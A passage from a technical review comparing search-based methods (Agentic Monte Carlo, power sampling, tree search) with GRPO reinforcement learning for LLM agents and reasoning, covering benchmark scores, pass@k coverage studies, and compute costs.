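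A user who can't identify the best run would still benefit from having more good ones to choose from. For Llama agents, Hwang and colleagues also averaged the scores of the best five runs out of 15 on each task. AMC raised this average from 0.202 to 0.371 on WebShop, from 0.183 to 0.226 on SciWorld and from 0.215 to 0.462 on TextCraft. The five runs were again chosen using the environment's reward, but their average depends less on a single lucky run.

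Selection by true reward also means that the benchmark scores don't measure how well AMC approximates π*, the policy that reinforcement learning aims at. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for success, π* succeeds 40% of the time if the original agent succeeds 20% of the time. For the same agent, picking the best of 15 ordinary runs by true reward succeeds 96% of the time. The proper approximation to π* is a single run drawn according to AMC's final weights, which would usually score well below the run that Hwang and colleagues kept.

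## Agentic Monte Carlo against GRPO: scores and costs

AMC and GRPO both approximate the policy π*, AMC by search and GRPO by training. Hwang and colleagues compared them on SciWorld, the simulator of elementary science tasks. They propose AMC for cases where GRPO is impossible, not as a replacement for it, and they treat GRPO as an "oracle", a reference point that the owner of a black-box agent couldn't reach by training. They still report that AMC overtakes GRPO once it has enough runs, but that result depends heavily on how good the GRPO training was.

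### Two comparisons on SciWorld

In the first comparison, both methods start from Qwen-2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. GRPO trains this model as the agent, while AMC uses it as the agent without further training and trains a second copy as the value model. Using the same starting model separates the effect of search from the effect of its strength.

The second comparison is between AMC with GPT-5.1 as the agent and GRPO on Qwen-2.5-7B. Both methods train a model that starts from Qwen-2.5-7B, but AMC trains it as a value model and GRPO trains it as the agent. A win for AMC here shows only that searching with a strong closed model can beat training a small open one.

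The GRPO scores in Hwang and colleagues' main figure come from *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for training agents by reinforcement learning. The trained 3B model scored 0.225 and the trained 7B model 0.505, compared with 0.010 and 0.015 before training. With 25 runs per task, AMC scored higher than the trained 3B model. With GPT-5.1 and five runs per task, it scored higher than the trained 7B model. Best-of-5 with GPT-5.1 scored lower than AMC.

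### The rerun without leaked tasks

Xi and colleagues had not released their trained models, so Hwang and colleagues also trained their own. They found that the AgentGym-RL code leaked 30% of the test tasks into the practice tasks. This can inflate scores, because an agent that has practised on a test task may repeat what worked. They removed the leak and trained for two epochs (passes through the practice tasks). The costs in the table are in US dollars.

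| Agent | Method | Score | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GRPO, single run | 0.182 ± 0.001 | 395.24 | 5.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GRPO, best-of-5 | 0.185 ± 0.003 | 395.24 | 12.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GRPO, best-of-20 | 0.187 ± 0.001 | 395.24 | 50.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | AMC, 5 runs | 0.133 ± 0.006 | 147.51 | 47.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | AMC, 20 runs | 0.216 ± 0.004 | 147.51 | 210.73 |
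| Qwen-2.5-7B | GRPO, single run | 0.183 ± 0.001 | 702.64 | 10.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GRPO, best-of-5 | 0.190 ± 0.001 | 702.64 | 55.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | GRPO, best-of-20 | 0.194 ± 0.001 | 702.64 | 231.80 |
| GPT-5.1 | AMC, 5 runs | 0.518 ± 0.030 | 138.39 | 57.97 |

With the same 3B model, AMC with five runs scored lower than a single run of the trained agent. When both had 20 runs, AMC scored 0.029 higher. The subtask scores that Xi and colleagues published are consistent with a test set of 200 tasks, in which case the lead would be about six tasks.

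The standard errors understate the uncertainty in this lead. They come from three trials with the same trained models, so they leave out variation between training runs. They also leave out variation from the choice of test tasks. A different set of 200 tasks would typically move a score near 0.2 by about 0.03, although the two methods' scores would partly move together.

The GPT-5.1 result is much clearer. Its score of 0.518 is more than two and a half times the trained 7B model's best score, a difference too large for sampling error of this size to explain.

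### Why extra samples barely helped the trained agent

With 20 attempts at each task, the trained 3B agent's score rose only from 0.182 to 0.187, the equivalent of one more task in 200. If the agent had an independent 18% chance on every task at every attempt, 20 attempts would solve 98% of the tasks. It must therefore be succeeding at nearly the same tasks each time and failing at nearly all the others. Hwang and colleagues say this is because the policy has already converged.

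GRPO can produce this pattern because, after many rounds, the agent does almost the same thing on every attempt at a task. When those attempts all score the same, GRPO gets no further training signal from that task.

Xi and colleagues describe a failure by their trained agent, which had to measure the melting point of water and then choose a red or a green box according to the result. It found the thermometer, but the simulator twice rejected its command to focus on the water. The agent then recalled that water melts at 0 degrees and chose the red box without measuring anything, which scored zero. If an agent did this on every attempt, sampling 20 runs would not help, because all of them would contain the same mistake.

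An untrained agent fails in more varied ways. In another example, the task was to focus on a living thing and move it to a purple box in the bedroom. The untrained agent tried an invalid command on a beehive, then focused on a flower pot instead of the tree in it, which ended the run after two steps with a score of zero. The trained agent picked up a banana tree, focused on it, opened the bedroom door and put the tree in the box. Training had taught it how the simulator works. An untrained agent gets these details right only occasionally, but search can succeed with only one good run. If an agent had a 1% chance of solving each task on any attempt, it would solve about 18% of the tasks within 20 independent attempts.

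Training doesn't always remove the benefit of sampling. The conference version of *AgentGym-RL* reports that its trained 7B agent's score on SciWorld kept rising with more samples. Its pass@2 was higher than the pass@64 of every untrained model in that test, including one with 235 billion parameters. The flat scores in the rerun may therefore reflect those particular training runs more than GRPO in general.

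### A selected run against an unselected one

AMC scores 0.216 when it makes 20 runs per task and keeps the one with the highest true reward. The trained agent scores 0.182 from a single run. This comparison favors AMC, because picking its best run requires the true reward at test time, while the trained agent needs the reward only during training. It is fairer to compare AMC with the trained agent's best-of-20 score, which uses the same number of runs and the same selection rule.

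A user who can't see the true reward would have to compare one run of the trained agent with the run that AMC's value model ranks highest. Hwang and colleagues report no scores for AMC runs chosen this way. The trained agent's score would stay at 0.182, so AMC would lose its lead if imperfect selection lowered its score by 16%.

Imperfect selection could easily lower the scores by more than that. At the 48% recovery rate that Landesberg measured for Claude Sonnet 4 on chat answers, AMC would raise the 3B model's score from 0.010 without training to only about 0.11, well below GRPO. At the same rate, GPT-5.1 would rise from its single-run score of 0.090 to about 0.30, still above the trained 7B model.

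### Would stronger training change the result?

The 7B model scored 0.505 in the published results and 0.183 in the rerun, and the leak can explain only part of the difference. A score of 0.505 means 101 solved tasks out of 200. Even if the agent solved all 60 leaked tasks only because it had practised on them, it would still have solved 41 of the other 140, or 29%. Unless that practice also helped with the other tasks, at least ten points of the drop must have another cause.

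Shorter training is one possible explanation. Xi and colleagues sampled eight runs per task at temperature 1, allowed up to 20 steps in each, and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The SciWorld training curve in the conference version of *AgentGym-RL* covers about 600 updates. Hwang and colleagues report training for two epochs but not the number of updates or the other settings. At the hourly price they quote, their costs correspond to about 18 hours of training on eight A100 GPUs for the 3B model and 32 hours for the 7B model.

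The rerun also gave almost identical scores for the 3B and 7B models, whereas the published 7B score was more than twice the 3B score. This suggests that the larger model stopped improving early or did not train long enough to use its extra capacity.

Different scoring rules may also account for some of the gap. The published scores match whole numbers of solved tasks, but Hwang and colleagues describe a SciWorld reward that gives partial credit for completed stages and can subtract a point when the agent departs from the required procedure. Partial credit would raise a score and penalties would lower it, so the direction of the overall effect is unclear. The rerun avoids this problem by scoring both methods the same way.

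Better training methods can also raise the score. Xi and colleagues found, in a web-search environment, that agents' performance improved quickly and then collapsed if they were allowed many steps from the start of training. Training with a low step limit was stable but held back later progress. Their method, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a low limit and raises it in stages. On SciWorld, the 7B model scored 0.570 with this method and 0.505 with ordinary GRPO, although the leak may have inflated both scores.

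GPT-5.1's large advantage disappears against these published scores. Its 0.518 with five runs is within one standard error of 0.505 and below 0.570. If the leaked tasks contributed as much as possible to the two trained models' scores, those models would fall to about 0.29 and 0.39 on the remaining tasks, and GPT-5.1 would keep a clear lead. A well-trained 7B model without the leak would probably score between these extremes, narrowing the gap considerably even if it didn't close it.

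For the 3B model, the published score of 0.225 is slightly higher than AMC's 0.216 with 20 runs. But it comes from only 45 solved tasks, fewer than the 60 that leaked, so it doesn't measure how well the model would do on unseen tasks. In the rerun, a single run of the trained 3B agent would match AMC with 20 runs if it solved about seven more tasks in 200. Longer or better-tuned training could plausibly achieve that.

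### Paying once or paying for every task

Hwang and colleagues based their costs on Amazon's cloud prices in April 2026. GRPO training used a machine with eight A100s at $21.96 per hour. They priced the rest of the GPU work at $5.27 per hour, the rate for a single RTX 6000 card.

With the 3B model, GRPO costs $395.24 before the agent does any useful work and then $5.27 for each round of inference. AMC with 20 runs costs $147.51 in advance, which pays for the practice runs and the value model, and then $210.73 per round. After n rounds the totals are equal when

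395.24 + 5.27n = 147.51 + 210.73n,

which gives n ≈ 1.2. If a round is one pass through 200 test tasks, GRPO becomes cheaper after about 240 tasks. Hwang and colleagues don't say whether their inference figures cover one pass or all three trials. If they cover three, the break-even point is about 720 tasks.

The AMC paper concludes that AMC outperforms GRPO at the same number of runs and costs less in total. With 20 runs each, this is true for the first round, where AMC costs $358 and GRPO $445. GRPO becomes cheaper after about 1.5 rounds, because each round of best-of-20 with GRPO costs only $50.05. With five runs each, AMC is again cheaper for the first round but scores lower.

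AMC's inference is expensive partly because it makes 20 runs, but each run also costs about four times as much as a run in the trained agent's best-of-20. The value model probably doesn't explain the difference, since it uses little compute compared with the agent. The trained agent may finish in fewer steps or write less at each step. If so, training reduces the cost of each run as well as the number of runs needed.

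For the second pair, the equation is

702.64 + 10.54n = 138.39 + 57.97n,

and the totals meet at about 12 rounds. That is about 2,400 tasks if each round is one pass, or 7,100 if it is three. The next table shows how the total costs grow, with a single run per task for GRPO.

| Rounds | GRPO, 3B | AMC, 3B, 20 runs | GRPO, 7B | AMC, GPT-5.1, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $401 | $358 | $713 | $196 |
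| 10 | $448 | $2,255 | $808 | $718 |
| 50 | $659 | $10,684 | $1,230 | $3,037 |

After 12 rounds, the trained 7B agent has a lower total cost than GPT-5.1 with search, but in the rerun it scores barely a third as much. Measured by total cost divided by score, it breaks even only after about 66 rounds. If the same training budget had produced the published score of 0.505, it would still break even at about 12 rounds. The case for search with GPT-5.1 therefore depends more on how well the trained agent scores than on the price of computing.

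The GPT-5.1 costs are also the least certain, because Hwang and colleagues don't separate the API charges from the cost of running the value model. A change in the API price or a model that writes more tokens per step would move the break-even point.

A new kind of task may require new training for GRPO, and new practice runs and a new value model for AMC. AMC costs less to set up and needs only a workstation. A laboratory with 150 tasks to do once would spend less on search with the 3B model than on training it. At 150 similar tasks a day, training would become cheaper within a week under either reading of the inference costs.

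## Whether training finds answers that sampling cannot

In the SciWorld rerun, 20 attempts by the trained agent solved hardly more tasks than one attempt did. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of good answers the model could already give and makes other answers rarer. If that were all it did, a user with a perfect verifier and enough samples would not need training. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the answers and it is practical to sample hundreds per problem.

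### Pass@k before and after training

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the pass@k of models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, each alongside a version that other researchers had trained with GRPO. The problems ranged from school exercises (GSM8K) to AIME24, a set of 30 hard problems from a US competition. They sampled 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the competition sets. They also tested models on programming and on questions about images.

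The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

Curves cross this way if training makes easier problems more reliable and harder ones less so. Suppose a base model solves 60 of 100 problems with probability 20% per attempt and the other 40 with probability 2%. Training raises the probability to 80% on the easier problems and lowers it to 0.1% on the harder ones. Pass@1 rises from 13% to 48%, but the base model overtakes the trained one at k = 10. At k = 256, the base model solves nearly all 100 problems and the trained model solves 69.

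Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| GRPO steps | Practice, pass@1 | Practice, pass@256 | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
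| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on held-out problems came in the first 150 steps, when coverage had barely changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The loss of coverage is small at first and grows with training, at least over a run of this length. Models trained with five other algorithms ended within about 2 points of the base model's pass@256 on these problems, and three of them slightly exceeded it.

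Even after 450 training steps, the trained model solved 28% of the held-out problems in a single attempt, while the base model solved 69% at least once in 256 attempts. A user with a perfect verifier would therefore solve far more of them by searching with the base model, using up to 256 times as many samples.

A model with hundreds of attempts can guess a numerical answer without solving the problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where lucky guesses are rare because a program must pass all its unit tests.

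The lists of solved problems also overlap almost completely. On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed four that the base model had solved and solved one that the base model had not. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, likewise found that more questions went from having verified successes before training to having none afterward than the reverse.

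Less varied output only partly explains why the RL-trained model solves fewer problems than the base model at large k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, increased the number of problems solved at every k. The limit therefore seems to come from training a model only on its own samples.

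Newer base models also have wide coverage. According to the model report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base and Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-Base can solve difficult tasks without worked examples in the prompt, even when few of their samples are correct.

### Zero probability and very low probability

An answer that never appeared in 1,024 samples may still be one that the base model can give. A language model assigns every token a probability above zero, so at temperature 1 every finite text has some chance of appearing, including the correct solution to any problem that has one. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k even random tokens would produce a correct solution. (Settings such as top_p do create true zeros, because they exclude the least probable tokens. Yue and colleagues used a top_p of 0.95.)

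The cost of finding an answer by sampling depends on how rare the answer is. If n independent samples all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 4.6% after 64 failures and 0.3% after 1,024. Finding an answer of probability p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p samples, or 300 for a one-in-a-hundred answer and 3 million for a one-in-a-million answer. At one cent per sample, 3 million samples would cost $30,000 for a single task.

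Reinforcement learning can in principle do much better than search when correct answers are rare. The ideal trained policy π* multiplies the base probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. But with β = 0.05, the odds of a correct answer increase by a factor of e²⁰ ≈ 485 million, which raises a success rate of one in a million to 99.8%. Training could therefore solve tasks that no practical search would, even if it only reweighted the base model's answers.

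In practice, training also has to sample a correct answer before it can reinforce it, but unlike repeated sampling from fixed weights, it can build on easier tasks. Suppose a solution needs five unfamiliar steps and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time. It would get all five right about once in ten billion attempts. If other practice tasks each need only one of these steps, a few hundred attempts at each task are enough to find them. Once training has raised the success rate of every step to 90%, the model completes the full solution 59% of the time.

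### Power sampling

If training on mathematics mostly sharpens the base model's own preferences, a sampler might be able to do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling. Its target is the base model's distribution over whole texts raised to a power,

target(x) ∝ p(x)^α,

where p(x) is the base model's probability for the text x. They used α = 4, so a text that is twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable. The target contains no reward, and the method uses no verifier.

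Lowering the temperature to 1/4 differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens the probabilities one token at a time, without regard to what follows. Suppose the first word "A" leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and "B" leads to three different answers with probability 0.2 each. Low-temperature sampling weights "A" by 0.4⁴ and "B" by 0.6⁴, so it produces "A" only 16% of the time. The power distribution weights "A" by 0.4⁴ and "B" by 3 × 0.2⁴, so it produces "A", the start of the most probable answer, 84% of the time.

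Sampling from the power distribution directly would require a sum over all possible texts. Karan and Du instead used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a change and accepts or rejects it:

1. The base model writes the next block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
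3. The program accepts the new version with probability min(1, (p(new)/p(old))^α × q(old)/q(new)). Here q is the probability that the rewriting procedure would produce each version, and the second ratio corrects for its habit of proposing some texts more often than others.
4. After ten such proposals the program moves on to the next block.

The table compares the results, in percent correct, with those of GRPO trained on problems from the MATH benchmark.

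| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Base | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
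| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

GRPO trained the Qwen models on mathematics but not programming. Power sampling came within 4 points of GRPO on mathematics with these models and did better on programming. Low temperature alone accounts for much of power sampling's gain, including 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH500. Power sampling's 60-point lead over GRPO on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini mostly reflects a failed training run, since GRPO hardly improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

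On MATH500, power sampling generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiplier is the number of proposals per block times the length of the answer, divided by four times the block size. With the same settings, it would be about 88 for answers ten times as long. Karan and Du point out that GRPO also generates many samples, so one round of training on an equally large set of problems would take about as much compute. But the trained model then needs only ordinary sampling to answer later questions.

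These results support the view that much of what GRPO adds on such problems was already probable under the base model. They can't show that training never does more, because power sampling can only favour probable texts. A correct solution that is ten times less probable than a wrong one becomes 10,000 times less probable at α = 4. Best-of-N with a good verifier would still select that solution if it were among the samples.

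Power sampling is also of little use on closed models. It needs the base model's token probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't return, and the model has to continue from the middle of its own answer, which Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't allow. For an agent, rewriting an earlier part of a run would also mean restoring the environment to that point.

*Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests two other samplers that target the same power distribution. The first is a form of sequential Monte Carlo, as AMC is, but takes its weights from the base model's probabilities instead of a value model. The second, replica exchange, keeps drafts of different lengths and repeatedly proposes to lengthen one by a block while shortening its neighbour. With a budget of 15 samples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 77.0% on MATH500 with sequential Monte Carlo and 74.6% with replica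 exchange, compared with 68.5% for low-temperature sampling. Both samplers improved faster with extra computation than Karan and Du's.

He et al. found that plain best-of-N matched sequential Monte Carlo and beat the other two samplers. They drew complete answers and kept the one with the highest probability under the base model. The benefit therefore comes from using the model's own probability as a verifier, and the more complex sampler adds little when the user wants one answer. This form of best-of-N needs only the probability of each complete answer, so it would run on any API that still returns log probabilities for its output.

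### Longer training and agents

The training run in the first table lasted 450 steps, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, a 2025 paper, argues that it can. It describes an early phase, when training concentrates on answers that already work and may narrow coverage, and a later phase, when prolonged training explores and expands coverage. On this account, Yue and colleagues stopped during the first phase. Their pass@256 was still falling at the last measurement, which is consistent with longer training either reversing the decline or failing to.

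Prolonged training is hard because the model's answers tend to become nearly identical, which leaves GRPO with nothing to compare. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a recipe that avoided this for about 16,000 GPU-hours. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It sampled answers at a high temperature, skipped problems on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and kept a small KL penalty. When progress stalled, it replaced the reference model in that penalty with the current model.

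Each such reset multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again, according to the formula for π*. In the ideal case, m rounds therefore have the same effect as dividing β by m, and the policy can move far from the original model without a large step in any one round. Pass@1 rose by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains are large for a point at which ordinary training might have stalled, but pass@1 would rise whether training found new solutions or made old ones more reliable.

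Training seems more likely to find new solutions in agent tasks, since these often need several dependent steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that require searching a small set of paragraphs. Half were comparison questions, whose two searches are independent. The others were bridge questions such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?", where the agent must find the director before it can search for the nationality. An agent limited to one search per attempt can't look up both facts, however many attempts it makes.

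The base and trained agents then got 64 attempts at each of 100 new questions per type, with up to five searches per attempt.

| Question type | Base solved | Trained solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (no search, no practice) | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On the bridge questions, the trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on tasks with dependent steps. They define expansion as solving a question that the base agent can't solve in any number of attempts, but testing the base agent 64 times can't establish that it would never succeed. If it answers a question correctly 2% of the time, it has a 27% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

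The numbers are also small. On mathematics, which the agent hadn't practised, there were three gains and three losses. The two types of search question together had 10 gains and 2 losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so there is some evidence of a real effect. But the gain was the same on both types, which gives little support to the idea that dependent steps are the cause.

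Training also lowered pass@1 on the bridge questions, from 36.3% to 33.5%, although GRPO is meant to raise it. The trained agent's searches were slightly more varied, averaging 45.5 different sequences per question instead of 40.1, which may explain part of its success at k = 64. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to a reweighting of strategies that the base agent already had, and their evidence is consistent with the trained agent finding rare solutions more often.

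Fine-tuning on 200 correct example runs had the opposite effect, cutting the average number of search sequences to 14.7. The agent could no longer answer seven bridge questions it had answered before, and it gained three new ones. Customers who use a vendor's fine-tuning service to train a model to imitate examples, and then search with that model, could lose coverage in the same way.

The gain on SciWorld was larger. Xi and colleagues' trained agent did better with two attempts than any untrained model did with 64, though leaked test tasks may have contributed. However, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that training has largely not taken agents past the base model's limits, and attributes this to sparse rewards and the huge number of possible actions. The agent results so far suggest that training can reach solutions too rare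 to find in 64 attempts, but none of them shows a solution that was impossible for the model before training.

### Updating the weights during a search

A program can also update the model's weights while it searches for a solution to a single task, so that later samples benefit from earlier ones. This is called test-time training. *MIGRATE* (Phan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) did this with GRPO. Each group contained fresh samples, some of the best solutions so far, and variations that the model wrote after seeing those solutions. The program scored the group, updated a small set of added weights and sampled again.

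They compared it with methods that kept the weights fixed. The clearest result came from a word game in which Llama 3.2 3B had 1,000 guesses to find a hidden word and was told how close in meaning each guess was. The figures are averages over 50 games, each played three times.

| Method | Weights | Hidden word found |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | Fixed | 2.0% |
| Variations on the best guesses | Fixed | 45.3% |
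| GRPO on fresh samples only | Updated | 10.0% |
| MiGrATe | Updated | 71.3% |

With the same number of guesses, updating the weights found many words that the best fixed-weight search missed. MiGrATe was the only method that found all ten hidden words at least once. This is direct evidence that training can reach answers too rare for fixed-weight search to find within a given budget, although the budget counts only guesses, not the computation for the updates. Showing the model its best guesses, which an API user can also do, gave most of the improvement over independent sampling without any training. Ordinary GRPO did much worse than this approach.

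The advantage was smaller on other tasks. In designing drug-like molecules, MiGrATe scored 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the best fixed-weight method. On 400 visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, it solved 22.25%, compared with 20.75% for the best fixed-weight methods, a difference of six puzzles in a single run. The word game gives a graded score for every guess, so the model can improve gradually, whereas a partly correct program for a puzzle may give less guidance towards the correct rule.

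### Training for best-of-N

Vendors have generally trained the models they sell with reinforcement learning, so an API user searches with a trained model and may never have access to the base model. If that training reduced coverage, best-of-N will gain less from a large N than it would with the base model.

Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on programming problems with GRPO, using the share of unit tests passed as the reward. On held-out competition problems, pass@1 rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but pass@128 fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The trained model would therefore be the better choice for a single attempt, although the original would do slightly better if a user could sample 128 attempts and had a perfect verifier to pick out a correct answer.

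This loss follows from the training objective, which is the average score of an attempt. Bagirov and colleagues changed the objective to max@k, the expected score of the best of k attempts. When rewards are simply right or wrong, max@k is the same as pass@k. To estimate max@k from n attempts, the program considers every subset of k attempts and credits each attempt with the highest score in every subset that contains it.

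The shopping agent's four attempts in the GRPO example scored 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With k = 2, they form six pairs. The best attempt belongs to three of them, each with a maximum of 1, so its credit is 3/6 = 0.5. The failed attempt also belongs to three pairs, with maxima of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so its credit is 2/6 ≈ 0.33. Each attempt that scored 0.5 also gets 0.33. After GRPO normalisation, the advantages are +1.73 for the best attempt and −0.58 for each of the others, while ordinary GRPO gives +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training now penalises the failure less, because a bold attempt that fails does little harm when a better one is in the same batch.

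GRPO often makes several updates from one batch, so the samples come from a slightly older policy than the one it is changing. Bagirov and colleagues' version adds an approximate correction for this. After one pass through the practice problems, it raised max@128 from 0.710 to 0.718 on the held-out competition problems, from 0.598 to 0.616 on LiveCodeBench and from 0.619 to 0.710 on MBPP. The model trained with the same objective but without the correction scored below the original model on the competition problems and LiveCodeBench.

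The new method improved single attempts less than ordinary GRPO did. On the competition problems, it raised the average score of one attempt from 0.317 to 0.370, while ordinary GRPO raised it to 0.397. Longer ordinary training also recovered some of the lost coverage. GRPO with several updates per batch and four passes through the data reached a max@128 of 0.627 on LiveCodeBench, higher than the new method after one pass, but it stayed below the original model on the competition problems. An API user can't apply either kind of training, but can test whether a vendor's newer model still improves as N grows before paying for a large batch.

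## Guided search for coding agents that cannot undo their actions

An agent that makes several complete attempts at a task repeats the same early steps each time, even if only a late step went wrong. Tree search avoids this by going back to an earlier state and trying a different action from there. This requires restoring the earlier state, which is often impossible after an agent has run commands on a computer.

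### Tree search on text and websites

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, adapted Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo used, to LLM agents. Their method, LATS, builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch an action. To decide where to continue, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

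V + w √(ln N_p / N).

Here V is the child's estimated value, N and N_p are the number of times the search has visited the child and its parent, and w sets how much the search favours unexplored branches. Suppose w = 1 and the parent has nine visits. A child with value 0.6 and eight visits scores 1.12, while a child with value 0.4 and one visit scores 1.88, so the search tries the less explored child next.

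The agent proposes several actions from the node it reaches, and the program carries out each one. An LLM scores the resulting states, and the search follows the best one to the end of the run. The program then uses the reward to update the values along the path. After a failure, the LLM writes a note on what went wrong, and the program adds the note to later prompts.

With GPT-4, LATS solved 92.7% of the HumanEval programming exercises, compared with 80.1% for the model alone. On 50 WebShop tasks with GPT-3.5, it scored 75.9 out of 100, compared with 59.1 for the best of 30 ordinary runs. Zhou and colleagues cite scores of 62.4 for an earlier agent trained partly by reinforcement learning and 67.5 for a fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned agent met every requirement on more tasks than LATS, however (45% versus 38%), and LATS saw the true reward after each attempt.

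Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LATS assumes the agent can return to earlier states. This was easy on HumanEval, because each action was a complete program and going back only required resending an earlier prompt.

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) ran a simpler search on self-hosted copies of popular websites. At each state, the program takes the five actions that GPT-4o proposes most often. It asks GPT-4o 20 times whether the agent has succeeded, is on track or has failed, and averages the answers to decide which state to explore next. To go back, it resets the site and repeats the actions that led to the earlier state, because the browser's back button can lose text the agent has typed.

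Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, whose tasks require looking at images. A later tree search, *WebOperator* (2025), reached 54.6% on WebArena with GPT-4o.

Koh and colleagues also compared tree search with choosing the best of several complete runs on 200 VisualWebArena tasks, using the same GPT-4o value function for both. A single run solved 24.5% of the tasks. Choosing among complete runs levelled off at about 30% after seven runs, while tree search reached 37.0% with its largest budget, which can take up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent without search. Tree search reached 43.5% when the true reward replaced GPT-4o's scores, so better scoring could still have added several percentage points.

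### Why a program cannot restore a running container

A coding agent usually works in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., ICML 2025) discusses such environments. It calls an environment non-serializable if its state can't be saved at an arbitrary step and restored later, and if each action changes the environment in place, perhaps irreversibly. A search in such an environment can't return to an earlier state or copy a state to try two actions side by side.

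Saving a container's files is easy, but this doesn't save running processes, such as a web server or a test the agent may have started. The tool CRIU can save running processes, but Zainullina and colleagues point out that it doesn't reliably preserve shared memory or the channels through which processes communicate. Restored processes can also get new ID numbers, which breaks the links between a process and those it started.

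The program could instead start a fresh container and repeat the agent's commands. This is slow. If the agent has run a five-minute test suite four times, each return to that point takes at least 20 minutes. The result may also differ, because a command's effect can depend on the time, random numbers, an outside server or the order in which processes run. If each command has a 99% chance of having the same effect as before, replaying 50 commands reproduces the original state only about 60% of the time.

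### A critic for actions and finished runs

Zainullina and colleagues tested two methods that never need to undo an action. In one-step lookahead, a critic scores K proposed actions at each step, and the scores determine which one the agent takes. In trajectory selection, the agent runs N times in separate containers, and the critic's scores for the final action of each run determine which patch to submit.

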